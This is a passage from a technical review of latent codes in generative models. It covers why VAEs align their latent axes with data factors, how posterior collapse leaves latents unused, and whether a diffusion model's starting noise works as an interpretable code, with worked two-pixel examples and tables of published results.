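| Plain autoencoder | No | No | 0.09 ± 0.04 | 1.62 |

The full-covariance model has few dimensions, a KL term that limits its rate and no way for information to bypass the code. It still scores about the same as the plain autoencoder, and its columns are little more orthogonal than a random decoder's. The effect is weaker on less artificial images. For handwritten digits, the distance from orthogonality was 1.59 for a VAE and 2.11 for a random decoder.

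Allen's experiments separate rate from alignment more directly. On dSprites, disentanglement and orthogonality both broadly increased with beta when the posteriors were diagonal, but showed no clear trend with full-covariance posteriors, although beta penalizes the rate in both cases. Allen also lowered beta from 1 to 0.001 during training and obtained sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement. Since a low beta lets the rate rise again, a VAE can apparently keep its aligned axes without a tight limit on information.

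The largest control comes from Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They took a standard beta-VAE and passed the encoder's output through a normalizing flow, which allows correlated and non-Gaussian posteriors. The architecture, training procedure and form of the loss stayed the same. A more flexible posterior can match the prior better, so if independence between latents were the cause of disentanglement, the scores should have risen. Averages over 10 random seeds fell on every measure:

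| Score | dSprites, diagonal | dSprites, flow | 3D Shapes, diagonal | 3D Shapes, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | 0.19 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.30 | 0.18 ± 0.04 |
| MIG | 0.11 ± 0.07 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.18 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| SAP | 0.05 ± 0.03 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| BetaVAE | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.73 ± 0.07 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| FactorVAE | 0.65 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.84 ± 0.10 | 0.71 ± 0.08 |

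Scores vary widely between seeds. If the ± values are standard deviations, the drop in DCI is about 2.8 standard errors on dSprites and 3.6 on 3D Shapes, while the drop in the FactorVAE score on dSprites could easily be due to chance. A flow posterior may also change the rate that training settles on, and the scores aren't adjusted for this. Rolínek and colleagues made a smaller change, from a diagonal to a full-covariance Gaussian, which keeps the posterior Gaussian, and got the same result.

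In the diagonal column, a DCI score of 0.19 is far from one coordinate per factor, and on 3D Shapes some seeds scored far higher than others. The alignment we need to explain is therefore only a tendency, and a weak one on dSprites.

### Alignment without compression

Normalizing flows allow the opposite test, because their codes are not compressed. A flow's training also pushes the coordinates towards independence. To see this, split the VAE's expected KL term further than the two parts in the rate bound:

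$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) + \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

The middle term, the total correlation, is zero only if the coordinates are independent across the dataset. Many researchers thought this term caused disentanglement, and some VAE variants (FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE) penalise it more heavily. Simon and colleagues point out that a flow's loss contains the same term, but ordinary flows do not disentangle.

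They then trained 720 flows on synthetic vectors with 3, 6 or 9 known factors. Half of the flows had a penalty that is zero only when the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal. The flows without the penalty fitted the data equally well but failed to recover the factors. For 6 independent factors, the penalty raised the DCI score from 0.15 to 0.89. On the same task, a VAE scored 0.48 and a beta-TCVAE scored 0.68.

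The test was favourable because Simon and colleagues had generated the data through functions with orthogonal Jacobians, the same property that the penalty rewarded. They also used an additional loss, based on limited knowledge of the factors' range, because training got stuck in distorted solutions in some runs. Still, an uncompressed code became aligned once its training loss favoured orthogonal Jacobian columns. Alignment therefore doesn't require compression, and Rolínek and colleagues' controls show that compression alone isn't enough to produce it.

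### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved a well-known theorem that seems to rule out this match between single latents and single factors. For any distribution of two or more independent factors $z$, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ make every coordinate of $f(z)$ depend on every coordinate of $z$ while giving $f(z)$ the same distribution as $z$.

One such function converts each factor to a uniform variable using the factor's cumulative distribution function, converts that to a standard normal variable, rotates the result so that all the coordinates mix, and then undoes the two conversions. Independent standard normals remain independent standard normals after the rotation, so the output has the same distribution as the original factors.

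Suppose a decoder produces images from $z$. A second decoder that applies the inverse of $f$ and then runs the first decoder produces the same images from $f(z)$, with the same probabilities. Training on images alone therefore cannot reveal whether $z$ or $f(z)$ contains the real factors, and a code that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem covers learners that make no assumptions, and Locatello and colleagues say that suitable assumptions about both the model and the data could make the task possible. Simon and colleagues propose orthogonality as the missing assumption, which most of the scrambling functions would violate. In the two-pixel example, the aligned decoder's columns are orthogonal, while the rotated decoder's columns have a dot product of 0.9.

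In the same study, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds each. The choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. They did not find a way to identify the good runs without labels. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials on another dataset with the same disentanglement metric, and in 54.9% when the metric also changed.

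These results fit the orthogonality account better than they may seem to. The study compared different additions to the loss, but all six methods used a diagonal posterior, with one mean and one variance per coordinate, so the small influence of the objective is unsurprising. The large influence of the seed is harder to explain, though Allen attributes it to the identity encouraging orthogonality only on average and only in the regions the posteriors cover.

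### What orthogonality assumes about the data

Orthogonality alone does not determine the factors. Simon and colleagues give the example of a ball on a field, whose position can be described by $x$ and $y$, or by its distance and direction from the centre. Moving outwards is at right angles to moving around the centre, just as moving along $x$ is at right angles to moving along $y$, so both descriptions have orthogonal effects. Allen likewise cites a proof by Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) that orthogonal coordinate changes leave the factors undetermined.

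Simon and colleagues therefore add two conditions. First, every combination of factor values must be possible. On a rectangular field, any $x$ can occur with any $y$, but the greatest distance from the centre occurs only in the directions of the corners, so this condition selects $x$ and $y$ over distance and direction. Second, and more technically, the way the directions of change turn as each factor varies alone must determine how they turn when several vary together. They prove that, under these conditions and with a smooth, invertible decoder, the factors can be recovered up to their order and a rescaling of each.

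dSprites and 3D Shapes satisfy the condition on combinations, but photographs offer no such guarantee. Simon and colleagues' own example is altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but separable in principle, since someone can heat a room on a mountain. If a dataset contains no heated mountain rooms, though, a model trained on it has no evidence that the two are separate. Success on the synthetic sets is thus partly a fact about those sets, and it would be a mistake to expect the same from a VAE trained on ordinary photographs, let alone from a different kind of model.

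### Independence or orthogonality?

Researchers also disagree about what a factor is. Allen defines factors by statistical independence, and calls a decoder disentangled if the distribution of its noise-free images splits into independent one-dimensional parts, each controlled by one latent. Allen proves that the distribution splits this way exactly when the columns of the decoder's Jacobian are orthogonal and each column's length depends only on its own latent.

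Simon and colleagues define factors by their orthogonal effects and allow them to be dependent. They argue that hair length and gender are plainly different concepts, even though they are correlated in photographs of people. Under Allen's definition, the two could not both be factors of such a dataset. In the flow experiments, the orthogonality penalty worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. This supports the broader definition, at least on data built to fit it.

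Relying on independence also has a practical problem. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the latent dimensions less correlated in samples from the encoder, as intended. But people usually use the encoder's mean rather than a sample, and the total correlation of the means generally went up.

Neither definition always gives the factors that a person would want. Suppose two lamps shine on the two pixels. For each unit of brightness above its average, a lamp adds 0.79 units of light to the nearer pixel and 0.57 to the farther one. If the lamps' brightnesses are independent and normally distributed, the images have exactly the distribution in the example above. A VAE will learn the image's brightness and contrast, not the brightness of each lamp. Allen argues that this is not a failure, because the data contain no information about the original axes. No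 method could recover the lamps from these images alone, but someone who wanted to switch off one lamp would still have to change both latents.

This dispute matters less than it might for deciding whether the finding transfers to other models, because both sides agree that orthogonal columns are necessary and that the VAE gets them from its diagonal posterior. The standard image benchmarks can't resolve the remaining disagreement, since their factors are independent by design.

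### What diffusion and autoregressive losses leave out

A VAE's loss depends directly on the axes of its code. It has a separate variance for each coordinate, includes a penalty for making that variance small, and cannot express correlations between coordinates. A diffusion loss has none of these features. The noising rule adds the same amount of noise in every direction, on the same schedule for every image. Rotating this noise leaves its distribution unchanged, and training cannot give one direction more precision than another.

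The training loss does not favor any particular axes for the activations inside the denoiser either. Suppose a layer's output $h$ goes straight into a linear layer with weights $A$. If we replace $h$ with $Qh$ and $A$ with $AQ^\top$, for any rotation $Q$, the estimated noise $\hat e$ and the squared error stay the same for every input, because $AQ^\top Q h = Ah$. The same substitution leaves an autoregressive model's loss unchanged, because that loss depends on the activations only through the probabilities the model assigns to the next token. In a VAE, applying the substitution to the latents would change the loss, as the two-pixel calculation showed.

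This argument concerns only the losses. Some parts of a network, such as activation functions that act on each number separately, treat individual coordinates specially. The data may also give factors their own directions, though not necessarily along coordinates, as happens in GANs. Experiments have to establish whether that happens in a denoiser or a token predictor. The VAE result gives no reason to expect that changing a single activation in these models will change one thing in the picture.

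Orthogonality could be deliberately built into generators that lack it. Simon and colleagues see it as a design principle for other generators and cite work that has applied it to GANs and diffusion models. Their own penalty would be hard to use at that scale because it requires computing the full Jacobian at every training step. For a map from Stable Diffusion's starting noise to its final state, with 16,384 numbers on each side, the Jacobian has about 268 million entries per image.

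## Why VAEs leave latents unused

A trained beta-VAE often has unused latents. Rolínek and colleagues call a latent passive if the encoder gives it a mean near 0 and a variance near 1 for every image, and it has no effect on the decoder's output. An active latent has a variance far below 1, so it records something about the image precisely. A few active latents typically hold all the information the decoder receives about the image, and a larger beta leaves fewer of them.

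Unlike axis alignment, this finding does come from a limited rate, which the KL term enforces.

### The two pixels again

In the two-pixel images, shared brightness has variance 1.9, contrast has variance 0.1, and the decoder's noise has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.05$. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) gives an exact solution for linear VAEs of this kind at any $\beta$. A latent stays active only if the variance $\lambda$ of its direction exceeds $\beta\sigma^2$.

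A short calculation gives the same rule. If a latent carries $R$ nats about a direction with variance $\lambda$, the smallest squared error it can leave there is $\lambda e^{-2R}$. The direction then contributes

$$\frac{\lambda e^{-2R}}{2\sigma^2} + \beta R$$

to the loss. Starting from $R = 0$, each nat lowers the first term by about $\lambda/\sigma^2$ and raises the second by $\beta$, so information pays for itself only if $\lambda/\sigma^2 > \beta$. That ratio is 38 for brightness and 2 for contrast. Where information does pay, the two effects balance at $R = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/\beta\sigma^2)$.

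| Beta | Brightness latent (nats) | Contrast latent (nats) | Total rate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.35 | 2.17 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a beta of 4, the decoder predicts the same value for both pixels of each image and models the contrast between them as noise. At a beta of 38, posterior collapse is complete: the brightness latent is also unused, and every code decodes to the average image.

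Raising beta from 1 to 4 also reduces the information in brightness, the latent still in use. Building the VAE with one latent instead of two would have removed contrast but left brightness at 1.82 nats. Wang and Ziyin compare these two cases to soft and hard thresholding in statistics, respectively. Limiting dimension reduces the number of latents, but only a penalty on rate leaves some of the model's latents unused.

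Some latents are neither active nor passive by Rolínek and colleagues' definition. For example, the contrast latent has a posterior variance of 0.5 at a beta of 1. The split between active and passive latents is usually sharper in deep VAEs, and *λ-VAE* (2026) argues that this split is both a sign of collapse and a cause of further collapse.

The linear rule also roughly predicts collapse in nonlinear networks. Wang and Ziyin trained nonlinear VAEs with five latents on handwritten digits, using values of beta at which the linear theory predicted that one more latent would go unused. With each higher value, the generated digits became blurrier and less varied, until the output was constant. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* that a nonlinear VAE collapses completely once the decoder's noise variance exceeds the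 largest eigenvalue of the data. On synthetic data with a largest eigenvalue of 1, the KL term fell to zero at a noise variance of 1.

Their argument only tests whether the collapsed solution is stable against small changes, though, and a much better solution may exist further away. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common images, each with a single lit pixel of brightness 30 in a different place, and the decoder noise has variance 1. The largest eigenvalue of the data covariance is 0.9, which is below the noise variance, so the criterion predicts collapse. Yet a code that identifies the lit pixel would reduce the reconstruction loss by about 450 nats while carrying only about 7 nats of information.

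### Collapse without a KL term

Because the KL term pulls the encoder's distribution towards the prior, many researchers blamed it for posterior collapse. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, showed that a linear model can leave latents unused even when training maximises the exact $\log p(x)$, with no KL term at all. (The ELBO is the lower bound $\mathcal{L}(x)$.)

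In the two-pixel example, if beta is 1 and the decoder's noise variance is fixed at 0.2, the noise alone produces contrast with variance 0.2, twice as much as the images have. A contrast latent could only add more, so the model that assigns the images the highest probability has no such latent. A beta of 4 with a noise variance of 0.05 gives the same decoder.

Lucas and colleagues proved that, in a linear VAE, the bound adds no local maxima beyond those of $\log p(x)$. They then trained nonlinear VAEs with 200 latents on handwritten digits and counted a latent as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images. They fixed the noise variance in half of the runs and let training adjust it in the other half.

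| Noise variance at the start | Collapsed, noise fixed | KL term, noise fixed (nats) | Collapsed, noise learned | Final noise variance, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 29 | 74% | 1.32 |
| 1 | 27% | 125 | 48% | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 369 | 29% | 1.19 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 696 | 23% | 1.19 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 756 | 27% | 1.21 |

In the digit experiments with fixed noise, more latents collapsed at higher noise levels, as the linear rule predicts. The results for photographs of faces were less regular, with 81% of latents collapsed at a noise variance of 10, 3% at 1 and 33% at 0.1.

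The threshold alone does not explain the runs with learned noise. They all ended at nearly the same noise variance, so they should have had similar shares of collapsed latents, but the shares ranged from 23% to 74%. Deep VAEs must therefore also get stuck in different local optima depending on their initialization.

The run with the best bound on the digits started at a variance of 1 and left almost half of its latents unused, so an unused latent is not always a fault. Wang and Ziyin suggest that partial collapse may even be desirable, because it discards weak directions that are often mostly noise.

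Lucas and colleagues recommend learning the noise variance as a remedy, but Wang and Ziyin prove that a linear VAE with learned noise still collapses completely on some datasets unless beta is below 1. They attribute this to the part of the KL term that penalises the encoder's means. They also conclude that learning the encoder's variances makes no difference, which *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) disputes.

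### Measuring what each latent does

The KL term measures how much information a latent carries, not how much the latent changes the picture. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the effect on the picture directly. They trained six architectures on five datasets with three random seeds each, for 90 runs in all, and gave every model ten latent dimensions. Five of the architectures have continuous codes: a standard VAE, a beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and DIP-VAE-II, which penalises correlations between latents. The sixth, VQ-VAE, has discrete codes.

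They intervened at four levels:

- Input: change one factor of the image, such as position, and record which latents respond.
- Latent code: set one latent to a chosen value and decode.
- Activations: copy a neuron's activation from one image's run into another's.
- Mediation: measure how much of an input change's effect passes through a given layer.

The latent interventions give their main measure, causal effect strength (CES):

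$$\mathrm{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|d(z) - d(\tilde z_i)\|^2\big]$$

Here $d$ is the decoder and $\tilde z_i$ is the code with coordinate $i$ replaced by a value between −3 and 3. The score measures how much a latent traversal changes the decoder's output, and it is about zero for a passive latent.

Roy and colleagues report a trade-off between CES and disentanglement. On dSprites, a beta of 4 raised the DCI score from 0.10 to 0.31 and cut the average CES from 8.2 to 5.0. Across the continuous architectures, the correlation between the two measures was −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3D Shapes. Each correlation is based on at most five architectures, and there was no significant correlation on CelebA (photographs of faces) or SmallNORB (small grey images of objects).

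Much of this trade-off probably arises because the KL term shrinks the decoder's columns. In the two-pixel example, raising beta from 1 to 4 lowers their squared lengths from 1.85 and 0.05 to 1.70 and 0. CES depends on those lengths, so it falls whether or not the latents become better aligned. Roy and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the beta-VAE had a lower CES than the standard VAE on all five datasets but a better DCI score on only two.

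They attribute the beta-VAE's failures to a shortage of latents. A beta of 4 suppresses some of the ten latents, leaving too few when the number of factors is close to ten.

| Dataset | Known factors | Disentanglement, standard VAE | Disentanglement, beta-VAE | Beta-VAE latents with CES above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.10 (DCI) | 0.31 | 10 of 10 |
| 3D Shapes | 6 | 0.67 (DCI) | 0.81 | 10 of 10 |
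| SmallNORB | 5 | 0.27 (DCI) | 0.22 | 7 of 10 |
| MPI3D | 7 | 0.085 (MIG) | 0.049 | 8 of 10 |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.10 (DCI) | 0.09 | 10 of 10 |

MPI3D fits this explanation best, but even there eight latents remained for seven factors. On SmallNORB, the DCI score fell even though seven latents remained for only five factors. On CelebA, the fall is within the variation between seeds, and no latent dropped out. A CES cutoff of 1 is also not comparable across datasets, because the standard VAE's average CES is 3.4 on SmallNORB and 22.8 on 3D Shapes.

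The threshold rule suggests another possible explanation. A beta-VAE drops any factor whose effect on the pixels is too small to outweigh the KL penalty for encoding it, however many latents are available. If this happened on SmallNORB, doubling the number of latents wouldn't help, whereas it should if Roy and colleagues' explanation is right. They used ten latents throughout, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is correct.

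### VQ-VAE's near-zero effects

VQ-VAE had by far the lowest CES on dSprites, at 0.17, and only one of its ten dimensions scored above 1. Roy and colleagues describe its effects as near zero on every dataset, but they report an average of 9.4 on 3D Shapes, half the beta-VAE's 18.8.

The code still matters to VQ-VAE's output. The model also had the lowest reconstruction loss, and a decoder that ignored its code would produce the same picture every time.

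The low scores come from the codebook, as Roy and colleagues recognise. Changing one coordinate of the encoder's vector has no effect on the picture unless a different codebook entry becomes the nearest. Suppose a codebook contains only the entries (0, 0) and (4, 0), and an image's vector is (0, 0). Increasing the first coordinate has no effect until it passes 2, when the picture switches to the one decoded from (4, 0), and changing the second coordinate never has an effect. The second coordinate would score zero and the first would score low for small changes, even if the two entries decode to completely different pictures.

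The range of the sweep is also a problem. In a VAE, values from −3 to 3 cover nearly all of the prior. VQ-VAE has no normal prior on its vectors, so the same range could be much smaller or much larger than the distances between codebook entries.

The near-zero effects therefore come mainly from a limit of the method, though they also reflect that a single coordinate of a codebook vector isn't a separate control. The natural intervention is to swap one codebook entry for another and decode the result. Roy and colleagues propose this but leave it to future work.

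### Decoders that need no code

A linear decoder can cause collapse when its noise is too large. Collapse can also occur when the decoder is very powerful, for a different reason that *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) explains in terms of code length.

Suppose the decoder for the two-pixel images is autoregressive. It draws $x_1$ from a standard normal distribution, then draws $x_2$ from a normal distribution with mean $0.9x_1$ and variance 0.19. This reproduces the data distribution exactly without a latent code, and the average $-\log p(x)$ is 2.01 nats per image. The linear VAE with two active latents also averages 2.01 nats, because its code adds 2.17 nats and better reconstruction removes the same amount.

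When a decoder can model the images without the latent code $z$, a VAE that uses $z$ can at best match the loss of one that ignores it, and an inexact encoder would raise that loss. Ignoring $z$ avoids this increase because the true distribution of codes for each image is then the prior, which any encoder can match by outputting a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Chen and colleagues expect real encoders to remain inexact, so a decoder that can model the images alone does best by ignoring $z$.

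Other researchers had attributed this kind of collapse to problems early in training, when the code carries little information and the model can easily learn to ignore it. A common remedy is to phase in the KL term gradually. Lucas and colleagues found that the latents typically collapsed again once the KL term reached full weight, which suggests that problems early in training aren't the only cause.

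Chen and colleagues used this problem to choose what the code contains. They restricted the autoregressive decoder to a small window of neighbouring pixels, so it could model texture but needed $z$ for anything that spanned the image. On handwritten digits, the code carried 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits for the same VAE with a decoder that treated pixels as independent given $z$. Reconstructions kept the overall shape of the digit, but details such as stroke width sometimes changed.

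On CIFAR-10 photographs, widening the window left only rough shapes in the code. Colour was often partly missing too, because the decoder could predict it well from neighbouring pixels. When the researchers showed the decoder its window only in greyscale, more of the colour moved into the code. The method doesn't guarantee a meaningful code. Small local details can matter in handwritten characters from many alphabets, and some reconstructions became different characters.

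*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) also argues that an ordinary VAE uses its code only if the autoregressive decoder is sufficiently restricted. It changes the training so that the model incurs the penalty for storing information in the code whether or not the decoder uses it. Ignoring the code therefore no longer avoids that penalty.

Plain autoregressive image models are the extreme case of a strong decoder. They can represent any distribution of images through the chain rule, and their loss does not encourage them to encode an image in a compact $z$. Plain diffusion models can also learn the distribution without a separate code, and their usual loss does not penalize information in the denoiser's activations. Neither kind of model has a prior that unneeded activations would revert to, so there is no reason to expect the VAE's split into active and passive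 latents inside them.

A model may form useful representations even without pressure to form a code. Chen and colleagues thought it conceivable that the hidden units of autoregressive models hold meaningful representations.

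## Whether a diffusion model's starting noise is a latent code

The part of a diffusion model most like a VAE's latent code is the starting noise $x_T$. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, $x_T$ alone determines the image. But $x_T$ has as many dimensions as the image, nothing limits how much information it carries about the image, and training cannot shape how it encodes images.

### Pairing each image with one noise

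Because of the fresh noise in Ho and colleagues' sampler, the same $x_T$ can lead to very different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed this randomness without retraining the denoiser. Their sampler, DDIM, estimates the clean image and the noise in the current state, then recombines the two at a slightly lower noise level:

$$x_{t-1} = a_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + s_{t-1}\,\hat{e}$$

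Each sampling step computes its result from $x_t$ alone, so the starting noise $x_T$ determines the image. Sampling from the same $x_T$ with 20 steps and with 1,000 steps often gave images that differed only in minor details.

With ever smaller steps, DDIM approaches a differential equation called the probability flow equation. Khrulkov, Ryzhakov and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport*, write it with time running from image to noise:

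$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x - \nabla \log p_t(x)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy images at time $t$, and the gradient points towards more probable images. The denoiser supplies this gradient as $-\hat{e}/s_t$. Because the equation gives a single direction of motion at each point and time, two paths never merge. Each image therefore leads to exactly one noise sample, and following the path backwards recovers the image.

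Finding the noise for an existing picture is called DDIM inversion. Song and colleagues converted CIFAR-10 test images to noise and back. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the mean squared error fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0009 with 100 and 0.0001 with 1,000.

Inversion is approximate in practice because moving from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the denoiser's output at $x_t$, which is still unknown. The usual method substitutes the output at $x_{t-1}$. Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, measured the effect in seven diffusion models. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations between values within small patches of noise. The average was about 0.04 for true starting noise and between 0.045 and 0.50 for inverted noise, depending on the model. Inverted noise also varied too little in plain areas such as sky, where its standard deviation was between 0.34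 and 0.87 instead of 1.

Some inverted noises show the coarse outline of the original object, but much of this outline comes from approximation error rather than from how the model encodes shape. In plain areas, most of the error arises in the first tenth of the inversion steps. Replacing the earliest steps with ordinary noising largely removed the correlations in the noise without making reconstructions worse.

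### An encoder with nothing to learn

The probability flow equation contains only $p_t$, which depends on the data and the noising rule, so two denoisers with different architectures would pair every image with the same noise if both learned the data perfectly. In a VAE, by contrast, training determines what information the encoder puts in each coordinate.

The rate of $x_T$ depends on how we get from the image to the noise. If we apply the noising rule to a two-pixel image from the earlier example, $x_T$ carries about 0.00004 nats of information about the image. If we follow the probability flow equation instead, $x_T$ determines the image exactly. Noising therefore destroys nearly all the information in an image, but the noise that DDIM pairs with the image contains all of it, and the training loss does not penalize this information.

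Without a prompt, the starting noise is the only path by which information reaches the image. The noise is also dense, and if we treat the full series of denoising steps as one decoder, that decoder receives it only once. In these respects it resembles the code of a normalizing flow, a comparison that Song and colleagues also make.

The starting noise has no preferred axes. Noise is added equally in all directions, so rotating every image vector in the dataset would rotate the paired noises in the same way. Any connection between a noise coordinate and a particular pixel comes from the coordinates used to represent the image.

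### From two pixels to two noise values

Khrulkov and colleagues prove that for normally distributed data with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$, the ideal map is

$$x_T = \Sigma^{-1/2}x_0.$$

To see why, take one eigenvector of $\Sigma$, with variance $\lambda$. Noising gradually brings the variance in this direction to 1. The flow keeps each image the same number of standard deviations from the mean, so it ends up dividing the image's value in this direction by $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

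In the two-pixel images, the map multiplies brightness (variance 1.9) by 0.73 and contrast (variance 0.1) by 3.16. Written in terms of the pixels, the two noise values are

$$n_1 = 1.94\,x_1 - 1.22\,x_2, \qquad n_2 = -1.22\,x_1 + 1.94\,x_2.$$

Each noise value still correlates more strongly with its own pixel (0.85) than with the other pixel (0.53). The map also loses no information. It keeps contrast, which a VAE with a beta of 2 drops, and gives it the same variance as brightness in the noise.

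Generation reverses the map:

$$x_1 = 0.85\,n_1 + 0.53\,n_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.53\,n_1 + 0.85\,n_2.$$

Increasing $n_1$ brightens both pixels, the first more than the second, so it changes both brightness and contrast. Apart from the VAE's decoder noise, this mapping from noise to pixels is the decoder we got earlier by rotating the VAE's code by 45 degrees. A VAE with a diagonal posterior is penalized for that rotation, but a diffusion model is not.

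### How close the map is to optimal transport

An optimal transport map turns one distribution into another while moving points by the smallest possible average squared distance. Khrulkov and colleagues' theorem implies that the probability flow does this for normally distributed data. In the two-pixel example, the average squared distance between an image and its noise is 0.61. A code with one coordinate for brightness and one for contrast, both scaled to variance 1, would have the same standard normal distribution but an average squared distance of at least 1.60. The optimal transport map keeps the noise as close as possible to the image pixel by pixel, even though the other code would be easier to interpret.

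Khrulkov and colleagues conjectured that the same holds, at least approximately, for a very large class of distributions. They tested 300 random distributions in 2, 3 and 7 dimensions. For each, they sampled points, mapped them to their noises, and checked whether pairing the same points and noises differently would shorten the total distance. The largest relative difference in total distance was about $6 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. They got the same result for 500 photographs from each of three animal categories.

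The fifteen matching digits are weaker evidence of optimal transport than they seem. If the sampled points are far apart, a small error in the map will not change which pairing is best, and the two totals will still agree to the last digit. The test can therefore rule out large departures from optimal transport but may miss small ones. Khrulkov and colleagues say the match on photographs is unsurprising, given so few samples in so many dimensions.

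Lavenant and Santambrogio (2022), in *The Flow Map of the Fokker-Planck Equation Does Not Provide Optimal Transport*, then disproved the conjecture as an exact statement. They used the fact that a smooth optimal transport map has a symmetric Jacobian everywhere. If the flow were optimal for a distribution and all its partly noised versions, the map's Jacobian would have to commute with the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at every point, so that the order of multiplication would not matter. They slightly distorted a two-dimensional normal distribution so that these matrices do not commute at the origin. The flow is therefore suboptimal for that distribution or for one of its noised versions. Tanana (2017), in *Comparison of transport map generated by heat flow interpolation*, had already shown that a related map generally differs from optimal transport.

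Khrulkov and colleagues replied that their test found no difference between the two maps on the counterexample either, and that the maps differ only at one point. This reply is unconvincing, because two continuous maps that differ at one point also differ around it, and the test could easily miss such a small discrepancy. Still, Lavenant and Santambrogio accept that the diffusion model's map looks almost optimal numerically, and leave measuring the gap to future work.

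Whether the map is exactly optimal matters little for the comparison with VAEs, because either way training does not determine the map, and the evidence suggests that it keeps images close to their starting noise in pixel values. Khrulkov and colleagues suggest that a different diffusion process, based on distances between image features, might suit images better.

### The same noise in different models

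If the data largely determine the map from noise to image, models trained on similar data should give similar images from the same noise. Khrulkov and colleagues trained separate models on cats, dogs and wild animals. The same noise usually produced animals with similar poses and textures in all three. They also used a single model trained on many classes of photograph to generate a rooster, a pizza, a crab and a corgi from each noise sample, and the textures again matched. A GAN with class labels did not show the same effect.

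Hairstyle, moustache and apparent gender often carried over from a model of face photographs to a model of portraits. This is weaker evidence, since the portrait model started from the weights of the photograph model.

The starting noise has a more consistent meaning across models than a VAE code does, because the order and signs of a VAE's latents can differ between training runs. However, the noise's meaning is mostly about pixels.

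### Moving between noises

Interpolation is a common test of whether a latent space is organized. Researchers decode points between two codes and check whether one image gradually turns into the other. In a diffusion model, averaging two independent starting noises would halve the variance and give the denoiser an input unlike any starting noise from training. Researchers therefore use spherical interpolation, which keeps the variance at about 1.

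Song and colleagues describe their interpolations as semantically meaningful. But Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021), in *Diffusion Autoencoders*, report that when they used DDIM to interpolate between photographs of two faces, the in-between images kept the overall composition and background colours but resembled neither person. They also measured how abruptly the image changed during interpolation for 200 pairs of photographs, and found DDIM much less smooth than their own model, which adds a learned code.

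Part of the disagreement may come from inversion. Song and colleagues interpolated between freshly drawn noises, while Preechakul and colleagues had to get theirs by inverting real photographs. Staniszewski and colleagues found that inverted noises give worse interpolations and less expressive edits than true starting noises. Song's and Preechakul's groups also based their descriptions largely on example images, and "semantically meaningful" is a loose standard.

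Even perfect inversion would not guarantee a smooth change from one face to another. For the two-pixel images, the map is linear, so spherical interpolation halfway between two noises gives a blend of the two images' pixels. A blend of two face photographs would look like a double exposure, which rarely appears in the training data. The map for photographs must therefore be nonlinear enough to produce a plausible face instead, and the training loss does not require that face to resemble either original.

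Preechakul and colleagues attribute the shared composition and colours to the traces of the image that the noising rule leaves in $x_T$. Those traces have about 0.6% of the image's original strength and seem too weak to be the main reason. In the two-pixel example, the deterministic map would make each noise value correlate strongly with its own pixel even if noising left no trace of the image.

When Schaerf perturbed the starting noise, small changes gave similar images, but the output soon jumped to a completely different picture. Schaerf concludes that the noise is only partly smooth, affects only composition and is "not organized in any way". The last claim is too strong if it covers pixel-level similarity, because poses and textures carried over between Khrulkov and colleagues' models. The claim that noise affects only composition applies to models that also receive a text prompt.

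### What a text prompt changes

A text-to-image denoiser receives the prompt at every step along with the noisy state, so the image depends on both the prompt and the starting noise $x_T$. With a fixed prompt and a deterministic sampler, $x_T$ still determines the image, but the mapping between noises and images changes with the prompt. The same photograph can therefore correspond to different starting noises under different captions.

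Users choose a noise by setting the seed, the number that initializes the random number generator. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the same noise tends to give similar colours, poses and composition across different prompts. A lion and a cat generated from the same seed often have a similar arrangement. *Consistent Image Layout Editing with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that moving objects to a new layout sometimes fails when the noise is unsuitable. To fix this, its method pastes the objects where the user wants them on a blank background, partly inverts the result, and mixes it with random noise.

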